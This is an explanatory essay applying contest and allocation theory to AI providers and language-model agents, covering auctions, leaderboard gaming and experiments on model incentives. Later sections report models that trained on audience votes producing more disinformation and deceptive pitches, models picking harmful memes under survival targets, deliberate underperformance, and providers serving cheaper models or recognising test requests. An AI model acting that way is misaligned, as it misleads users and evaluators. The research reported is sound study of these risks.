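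A steeper allocation rule induces servers to work faster, up to a limit. Under balanced allocation, a server's share of the jobs is one half plus 0.5 times its lead in speed, so an extra unit of speed earns it 16 × 0.5 = 8 per hour. The marginal cost of speed is 8*μ*, so the server chooses a speed of 1. Linear allocation raises the multiplier to 0.71, so an extra unit earns 11.3 and the server chooses a speed of 1.41. Making the rule any steeper would not help. At a multiplier of 1, the same condition would call for a speed of 2, which costs twice what half the jobs bring in, so one of the servers would do better to refuse the work.

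Proportional allocation can reach the same speed if the buyer divides work in proportion to a power of each supplier's speed rather than the speed itself. With this cost function, the required power is the fourth, which Letina and colleagues' smooth rule for two agents also uses.

Linear allocation wastes some of the server speed it encourages, because it assigns each job on arrival without checking which server is busy. A job can wait behind another while the other server is idle. The common queue prevents this, but it still gives a slow server the next job whenever that server is free, so the server loses little by being slow. An earlier paper by Gilbert and Weng concluded that a buyer might have to accept idle capacity in return for stronger incentives.

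Cachon and Zhang show that a buyer can reward speed without leaving a server idle while jobs wait. Under their threshold policy, the faster server is the primary one, and the slower server gets a job only when the primary one is busy and already has a certain number waiting. By varying that number, the buyer can give a slow server the same small share it would get under linear allocation, so servers choose the same speed under both policies. Once the servers are equally fast, the number falls to zero, and the buyer never has to carry out its threat to leave a slow server idle while jobs wait.

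As with withholding, the threat has to be believable. If a server slowed down, the buyer would be tempted to switch to whatever routing is quickest at the new speeds. Cachon and Zhang assume the buyer keeps to the announced rule.

They also assume that the buyer can work out each server's speed exactly, and they leave the effect of sampling error open. A linear rule should still work fairly well with moderate error. If the speed estimates are right on average, the shares are too, except when an error is large enough to push a share to zero or one. With random job lengths, timing 100 jobs gives each speed to within about 10%, and errors of that size would rarely push a share to zero or one in the example. The company with two coding assistants has a harder problem, because the differences it wants to reward are smaller than the random variation in its scores.

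Dividing jobs by promised lead time weakens competition when the price is low. A server that wins more jobs has a longer queue, so to promise a shorter lead time it must add enough speed to handle the extra jobs as well. At a price of 6 per job, the servers could afford a speed of 0.87, but no smooth rule based on promised lead times gets them above 0.75. The same could happen to a company that ranks AI providers by response time, since sending more requests to the fastest provider may slow it down.

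Cachon and Zhang report that sending every job to both servers and using whichever finishes first tends to perform worse overall than linear allocation. This policy keeps both servers busy, but it gives them very poor incentives.

### Dividing the work or choosing one supplier

In the standard example, winner-take-all beat milder rules because it made shares respond more sharply to the score. In *Outsourcing via Service Competition* (2007), Saif Benjaafar, Ehsan Elahi and Karen Donohue found another possible advantage of choosing one supplier. They compared dividing demand according to the quality each supplier promises with giving all of it to one supplier, using the same rule to set each supplier's chance of being chosen.

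Suppose the whole contract is worth 1 to a supplier, and providing quality *q* costs *q*²/2 however much of the work it gets. Its share, or its chance of selection, is its promised quality divided by everyone's. If the buyer divides the work between two suppliers, each receives some of it and pays the full cost of its quality. The expected payoff is

share − *q*²/2.

If the buyer selects one, only the winner has to deliver, and the payoff is

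chance of selection × (1 − *q*²/2).

Promising more is now cheaper, because a supplier that loses pays nothing. The equilibrium qualities are:

| Number of suppliers | Work divided | One supplier selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The paper finds more generally that selection yields better service when quality has a fixed cost. In that case, only a buyer that divides the work needs to limit the number of suppliers. The two suppliers in the example also prefer selection, because it leaves each with an expected 0.40 instead of 0.375. If quality adds a cost only per request, the two approaches give the same result, because a supplier with half the requests pays half the cost.

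For AI providers, the answer depends on when they spend. Selecting one provider has the advantage when the contract promises dedicated servers or support staff, because only the winner pays for them. That advantage disappears when providers tune an assistant before the company's test, because every provider pays for the tuning, win or lose. Spending on computation for each request favours neither selecting one provider nor dividing the work.

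It also requires promises that the buyer can enforce, which rules out promises about hidden computation.

### Paying by the token

In the market that Artola Velasco and colleagues study, users always choose the best value (quality minus price), so they all go to the provider that can offer the most value. That provider then increases its profit by using more computation, as long as its offer still beats the best one any rival could make. It can therefore keep adding computation past the point where the extra accuracy is worth the extra cost.

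Their remedy is an auction for each task. Every provider chooses a level of computation and bids a quality and a price. The one offering the best value wins, and the user pays it

its quality − the value offered by the second-best provider,

with quality measured in dollars. The winner's profit is therefore its quality minus its cost, minus an amount it can't influence. It does best to choose the computation that makes quality minus cost as large as possible, and to bid its true cost so that it wins whenever winning is worthwhile.

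In the earlier example, the stronger provider sold 90% accuracy for $1.25, although 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 would have produced a larger total gain. In the auction, it offers 70% accuracy, which is worth $1.40 to the user. Its rival's best offer is 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50, which has a value of $0.50 after subtracting that cost. The auction gives the user only the gain that the second-best provider could have offered, so the user pays $0.90. The auction also guarantees the largest total gain, which rises from $0.80 to $1.15. But the provider's profit rises from $0.25 to $0.65, while the user's gain falls from $0.55 to $0.50.

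Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated both markets with real models. In one, nine providers each served a small Llama or Qwen model and answered school maths problems by generating several answers and keeping the best. In the other, three providers served small reasoning models.

| | Nine ordinary models | Three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total gain ÷ gain in the market | 1.19 | about 1.006 |
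| Change in total gain with the auction | +25% | +4% |
| Change in users' gain | +29% | +2.8% |
| Change in providers' profit | −28% | +200% |

The first row shows the *price of anarchy*, the usual measure of how much a market loses when participants act in their own interest. In the market with nine providers, they generated 16 answers per question without the auction and two with it. The auction does better than even the ordinary market's best outcome because it also sends every user to the provider that can offer the most value.

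The size of these effects depends on the simulation's assumptions. Each percentage point of accuracy is assumed to be worth $0.008 on these problems, and costs are inferred from list prices by assuming that every provider charges 25% above cost. The auction also needs someone to check the quality providers claim, which is easy for maths problems but hard for much other work.

### An auction that learns quality

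A buyer often doesn't know how well each provider will do the buyer's task until it has sent some requests. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, design a platform that learns each provider's quality while handling requests. The user sets a minimum quality, such as 60% of answers correct, and each provider keeps a standing bid for answering one request.

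The platform grades every answer and considers only providers whose average grade, plus a margin for error, meets the minimum. Of these, it usually picks the lowest bid, after an adjustment that favours providers it has tried less. The winner's payment depends on the next-lowest bid, not its own. Occasionally, the platform instead picks a provider it has tried too little and pays it the maximum price.

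If every provider bids its average cost so far, the platform sends all but a vanishing fraction of requests to the cheapest provider that meets the minimum. The average payment approaches the average cost of the second-cheapest such provider. At the best setting, the error over *T* requests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/3). Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that bidding this way gives a provider the best worst-case profit, since any request might be the last. A provider that expects repeat business might instead accept a loss now for an advantage later.

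The platform doesn't always save the user money. In simulations with 70,000 requests, it eventually sent at least 96% of them to the right provider. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the two qualified providers had similar costs, the winner's price settled 12% below its list price. On school maths problems, where the nearest qualified rival was much more expensive, the price settled 37% above the list price. These figures exclude rounds when the platform pays the maximum to try a provider. When competition is this weak, a buyer that can still pay list prices is better off paying them.

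This rule combines a quality target with winner-take-all competition on price. Rontogiannis and colleagues treat each provider's quality as fixed, so their results don't account for hidden effort. If providers could choose their effort, they would have no reason to exceed the minimum quality, because only the bid counts once they qualify. They might even fall short of the minimum, because with two providers and the platform's 95% confidence level, the margin for error is still about 10 percentage points after a provider has answered 1,000 requests. The platform also averages quality over a provider's whole history, so an assistant that solved 70% of its first 1,000 requests could solve only 50% of the next 1,000 and still average 60%. A company worried about effort would need to average over only recent requests, which would widen the margin for error.

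### Flat prices and cheaper models

When users pay a flat fee, a provider gains by computing less. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider that sends a subscriber's task to either a standard model or a slower reasoning model. If the answer fails, the subscriber can try again or give up, and the provider loses some future business when the subscriber gives up.

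Mahmood finds that if users are unlikely to cancel, the provider can gain by deliberately slowing its models. Suppose the provider has one model, and each answer costs it *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A patient user keeps trying until an answer works, which costs the provider *c*/*p* on average. If the model is so slow that another attempt isn't worth the wait, the user gives up after one failure. The provider then spends only *c*, but with probability 1 − *p* the user abandons the task and the provider loses future business worth *P*. Slowing the model is therefore more profitable whenever *P* is less than *c*/*p*. For example, if an answer costs $0.02 and works half the time, *P* must be less than $0.04. A company that moves its requests elsewhere after bad service raises *P*, which discourages slowing in the same way as an allocation rule.

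A provider can also advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing*, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, checked for this in the summer of 2024 by comparing the outputs of commercial services offering Llama models with those of the weights Meta had released. Of the 31 combinations of service and model tested, 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. This doesn't show cheating, because a service may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply or made a software error. But in all of these cases, a customer who chose a model by its published scores may get something else.

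A provider that serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises is harder to catch if it does so only some of the time, as Will Cai and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Suppose the advertised model solves 60% of a company's tasks and the cheaper one solves 50%. If the provider always serves the cheaper model, its expected score on a test of about 100 tasks is two standard errors below 60%. If it serves the cheaper model for one request in ten, the expected score drops by only one point, and the company needs nearly 10,000 tasks for that drop to equal two standard errors. A provider that recognises test requests can also serve the advertised model for those alone.

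### Leaderboards and the best of many versions

Many buyers start with a public leaderboard instead of running their own tests. A high rank brings a provider customers, so the leaderboard works as an informal allocation rule, although no one specifies how many requests the top-ranked provider will get. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

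Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large providers could privately test many versions of a model on this leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of several versions' scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one version's luck is below *x*, the best luck among *N* versions is below *x* with probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. The table gives the average best luck when luck is normally distributed. The last column applies it to the company's 100-task test, for an assistant whose true success rate is 60%.

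| Versions tested | Average luck of the best, in standard deviations | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 65.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 69.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.3 |

The gain grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *N*, so the first few versions matter most.

Luck alone adds much less on a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, a 400-point lead means winning ten votes for every one lost. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 27 identical versions would then gain about 13 points from luck, enough to raise a 50% win rate to just under 52%.

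The versions are unlikely to be identical, though. If their true appeal to voters had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would score about 42 points above the average version, and about 38 of those points would be real appeal. The leaderboard's operator replied that private testing was open to all providers and helped them find the version people liked best, and it disputed some of the paper's figures. Choosing versions this way improves the product if votes measure what users need, but it is gaming if voters favour flattering or long answers. Collecting fresh votes for the chosen version removes the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that comes from pleasing voters.

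Selecting among versions also changes effort, especially if only one provider can do it. Suppose A submits one version to the company's test and B submits ten. All eleven are equally good, and luck affects each one independently. B has ten of the eleven draws, so it wins 91% of the time under winner-take-all. In the standard example, the marginal incentive falls from 0.28 to 0.14 for both providers, as it does when one of them has a head start.

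If both submit ten versions, the contest is even again and effort rises to 0.49, because the best of ten scores varies less than a single score. But using only the best score ignores most of the information in the tests. If the company instead tests one version from each provider ten times, on different tasks, and averages the scores, effort rises to 0.89.

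## Do language models behave as the theory assumes when they compete?

Contest theory applies easily to an AI provider, because firms count their costs and want customers. It applies directly to a language model only if the model notices the allocation rule, works out what it implies, values a larger share, and changes its effort when the share at stake changes.

### Following the rules of a race

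In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play a simplified race between AI developers. In each round of the two-player version, both players choose to develop safely or unsafely without seeing the other's choice. A safe round moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5. An unsafe round also earns more, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100, and the players split it if they tie.

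Only a winner can then suffer a setback, which makes it lose everything it has earned. The probability is the fraction of rounds it played unsafely, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players that always play safe earn 59 each. If both always play unsafe, each can expect about 61 in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. Even in the 90% version, a player that plays unsafe for a single round against a rival that always plays safe wins the whole prize, which raises its expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

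Each of seven models played against itself, and the researchers compared the results with those of 340 people in an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

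Opus 5 responded to the rule, playing unsafe in nearly every decision in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it also played safe in the 60% version, where an evolutionary model of the game predicts 98% unsafe play. In all three versions, it made the choice that is best for both players if they choose the same way. Copies of one model would do this if each expected the other to reason as it did, but caution about a 60% risk would lead to the same choices.

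People also varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human players used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. In a contest with an exact score, the equilibrium requires each agent to be unpredictable, but a rival could easily anticipate a model that plays the same way almost every time.

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee that a model can apply them. The researchers questioned an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. An agent that can't do these calculations can't find its marginal incentive unless someone states it. The seven models in the main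 comparison may do better, but the researchers tested only Qwen this way.

### What being behind does

Only winners suffer setbacks, so a player that expects to lose the race has no reason to fear one and should take more risks. The agent that is behind does this in Liu's model of risky research. In the human data, people also played unsafe more often the further behind they were.

The models show no common pattern. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in races with three to five players.

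| Model and instructions | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

The first row looks like the human pattern and the second like its opposite, but neither shows how being behind affects play, because the researchers didn't assign positions at random. Unsafe play moves a player to the front, which makes leaders look reckless, but when everyone plays safe, everyone is tied for the lead and leaders look cautious. These two effects could produce both rows even if position had no influence on the models.

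The instructions affected play far more than position did. GPT-5.4-nano players in the lead went from 3% unsafe play to 99% when the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious. Across the models tested with the full range of descriptions, the increase was between 50 and 98 percentage points. How a deployed model competes may therefore depend mostly on the prompt its provider writes, and thus on the provider's incentives.

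### Paying to warn another agent

Malenfant's game tests whether models value a share enough to pay for it. In the game, a model can pay to uncover a hazard facing another agent. In the basic version, two agents each have a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The unsafe option usually has the highest visible value.

Each agent first chooses between answering its own question, worth 0.35, and giving up 0.10 to learn which option on the other agent's list is unsafe. An agent that learns this can then post a warning. Both agents then pick an option, and each earns 0.15 for picking its best safe option and another 0.50 if both do. If they warn each other, each can earn 0.55. If both answer their own questions and then pick the unsafe options, each gets 0.35.

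Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four leading commercial ones. Eleven of the open-weight models succeeded as a team in fewer than 2% of games, compared with about 12% for an agent choosing valid moves at random. Many of them failed for reasons unrelated to incentives, and a stronger incentive can't help much when a model's effort doesn't lead to a result. Gemma-2-2B paid for information 78% of the time, but useful warnings got through only 9% of the time. Mistral NeMo 12B followed the required format only 7% of the time. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol always succeeded, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 78% of games, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22% and Claude Fable 5 in none.

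Raising the price of information shows whether each model seems to follow its own payoff or the pair's. If the price is *k*, two agents that warn each other earn 0.65 − *k* each, so the pair gains from paying when *k* is below 0.30. But an agent that expects a warning anyway can answer its own question and earn 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, so a selfish agent should stop paying when *k* reaches 0.15.

Sol still paid in 99% of cases at a price of 0.15 and in 70% at 0.30, but in only 4% at 0.40. Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of cases at 0.30 and 13% at 0.40. Both mostly stopped paying at roughly the price where it was no longer worthwhile for the pair. Considering the joint payoff leads to more effort in this game, but it would lead to less when two agents divide a fixed resource, because their joint payoff is then highest when neither works.

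In a second test, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded if and only if the model paid, and varied the model's private share of the benefit. Five models each made 3,015 decisions. The table shows how often three of them paid when their share was just below, at or just above the break-even level.

| Model | 0.05 below | At break-even | 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|
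| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

These three followed the predicted boundary closely. The other two, Muse Spark and Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every combination of share and price. Muse Spark still paid 23 percentage points more often when its share was high than when it was low, but for Fable 5 the difference was about 5 points.

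In the first test, Fable 5 took the information in 56% of cases when it was free and in only 6% when it cost 0.15. In the other version of the game, the same model paid at a loss. A principal therefore can't assume that a model's cost of effort on one task will hold on the next.

Even the models that follow incentives well may not be precise enough to tell some allocation rules apart. In the standard noisy contest, the marginal incentive is 0.28 under winner-take-all, 0.31 under the best target and 0.34 under winner-take-all with a minimum score. Each step of 0.03 is as large as Opus 4.8's average error in locating the boundary. The same model should easily notice a change from a 70–30 division to winner-take-all, which raises the incentive from 0.11 to 0.28. In a real contest, a model would also have to estimate how much extra work improves its chances. The models in this game received a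 share of a team's success, which no rival could take from them.

Training can strengthen costly behaviour if the developer rewards its effect. Malenfant's CREDIT method does this by giving the model sets of games that look identical but have different hazards, and comparing the results when it pays and when it doesn't. The model can't solve every game in a set by guessing from the visible values. With instructions tuned this way, Muse Spark always paid and always succeeded, even when the hazards followed a new pattern. But models can also learn to underperform deliberately, as Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploration Hacking*.

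### Bonuses that exist only in the prompt

A principal might try to motivate a model just by telling it that it is competing for a bonus. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested such wording as part of an experiment with two models, 60 personal-assistant tasks and 240 runs. The wording had no detectable effect on success, but the test was weak because the models nearly always succeeded on all but the hardest group of tasks, leaving little room for improvement.

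Su argues that words like these aren't a real incentive, because nothing the model later receives depends on its results. In the same experiment, a policy that adjusted the computing resources for each task raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This suggests that models differ from employees, because a larger share of computation can improve a model's work directly, whether or not the prospect of receiving it motivates the model.

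Models sometimes respond to a bonus they are told about. In a cooperation experiment, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) added a bonus for sharing information, and some models began sending information that nobody had asked for. But they gave up nothing by sending it, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work harder for a bonus.

### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when training rewards competitive success. Models wrote sales pitches for electronics products based on Amazon listings, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

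GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 simulated people, each with a different biography. They read two messages about the same item, wrote down what they thought and chose one.

El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model to imitate only the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had produced it, so the winner supplied the whole training signal. *Text feedback* added training to predict what each audience member had thought. They then used GPT-4o to check the test messages for deception and other harmful content.

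These are the paper's main results:

| Task | Gain in audience | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

In the table, the gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the comparisons. The increases in harmful content are instead relative to the amount the untrained model produced, which was often very little.

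Deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase in disinformation on social media, from 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. Some of the new falsehoods were small. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, and one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't mention the material.

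The sales and election rows also combine results from different training runs, but matching the runs doesn't remove the pattern. Llama trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales and 4.9 in elections, while its deceptive marketing rose by 14.0% and its election disinformation by 26.2%.

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, but harm and audience size did not always increase together. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's deceptive pitches rose by 57% although its sales barely increased. Llama's social media posts won more of the audience while their disinformation decreased.

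The results also depend on who is in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of a biography. The trained models again won over more of the audience, and populism and deceptive marketing increased as before. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

In the one test with real people, participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. They chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as often as the simulated audience had. This supports the simulated gain in sales, but not the gains in votes or engagement. Participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Customers who discover a false claim after receiving the product can return the product, which would reduce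 the gain from lying.

The experiment shows that training on an audience's choices can increase gaming, but it doesn't show that picking a single winner is the cause, because no version rewarded every message that reached a fixed level of approval. If calling a watch case silicone makes people like a pitch more, it can also lift the pitch over that level. The competing messages in training came from the same model, as in GRPO, so the experiment also doesn't show how separately trained rivals would influence each other.

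### Has anyone compared a ranking with a target?

A brief search found no experiment that gave the same language models the same task under both a winner-take-all rule and one that rewards reaching a target. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) notes that tests of incentive design in live arenas are also rare. The rules of the arena it describes changed twice in two days, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

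In the closest experiment, from *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), models choose internet memes to post in a simulated market and earn points from the community's votes. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they mock a disability or present invented claims as facts. The experiment compares models that must reach a target to stay in the market with models that have no target.

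All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they had to reach the target, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The increase was present from the first round, before the models had any losses. Sakib and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the rule that eliminates models that miss the target, and less to the reward or to threatening language.

The change often didn't improve returns, which were lower under the target for six of the ten models and fell by 84% for GPT-5.1. Harmful memes had the highest base score for 70% of the events when a model posted them to a sympathetic community, but they also had a 30% chance of removal. The prompt included a warning that harmful memes might be removed but no explanation of how the scores worked, so the models were relying on their own assumption that shocking content is popular.

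The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the models were protecting themselves. In a follow-up, three models each advised a client instead of investing for themselves. If they had cared mainly about their own survival, they should have chosen harmful memes less often, but the rate rose by another 9 points on average. The models seem to have pursued the goal in the prompt regardless of whose market position was at stake. A principal may therefore be able to influence a model's behaviour by giving it a target. But the experiment doesn't show whether a target would make a model work harder, because it measured only which memes the models chose, and choosing a better one took no extra work.
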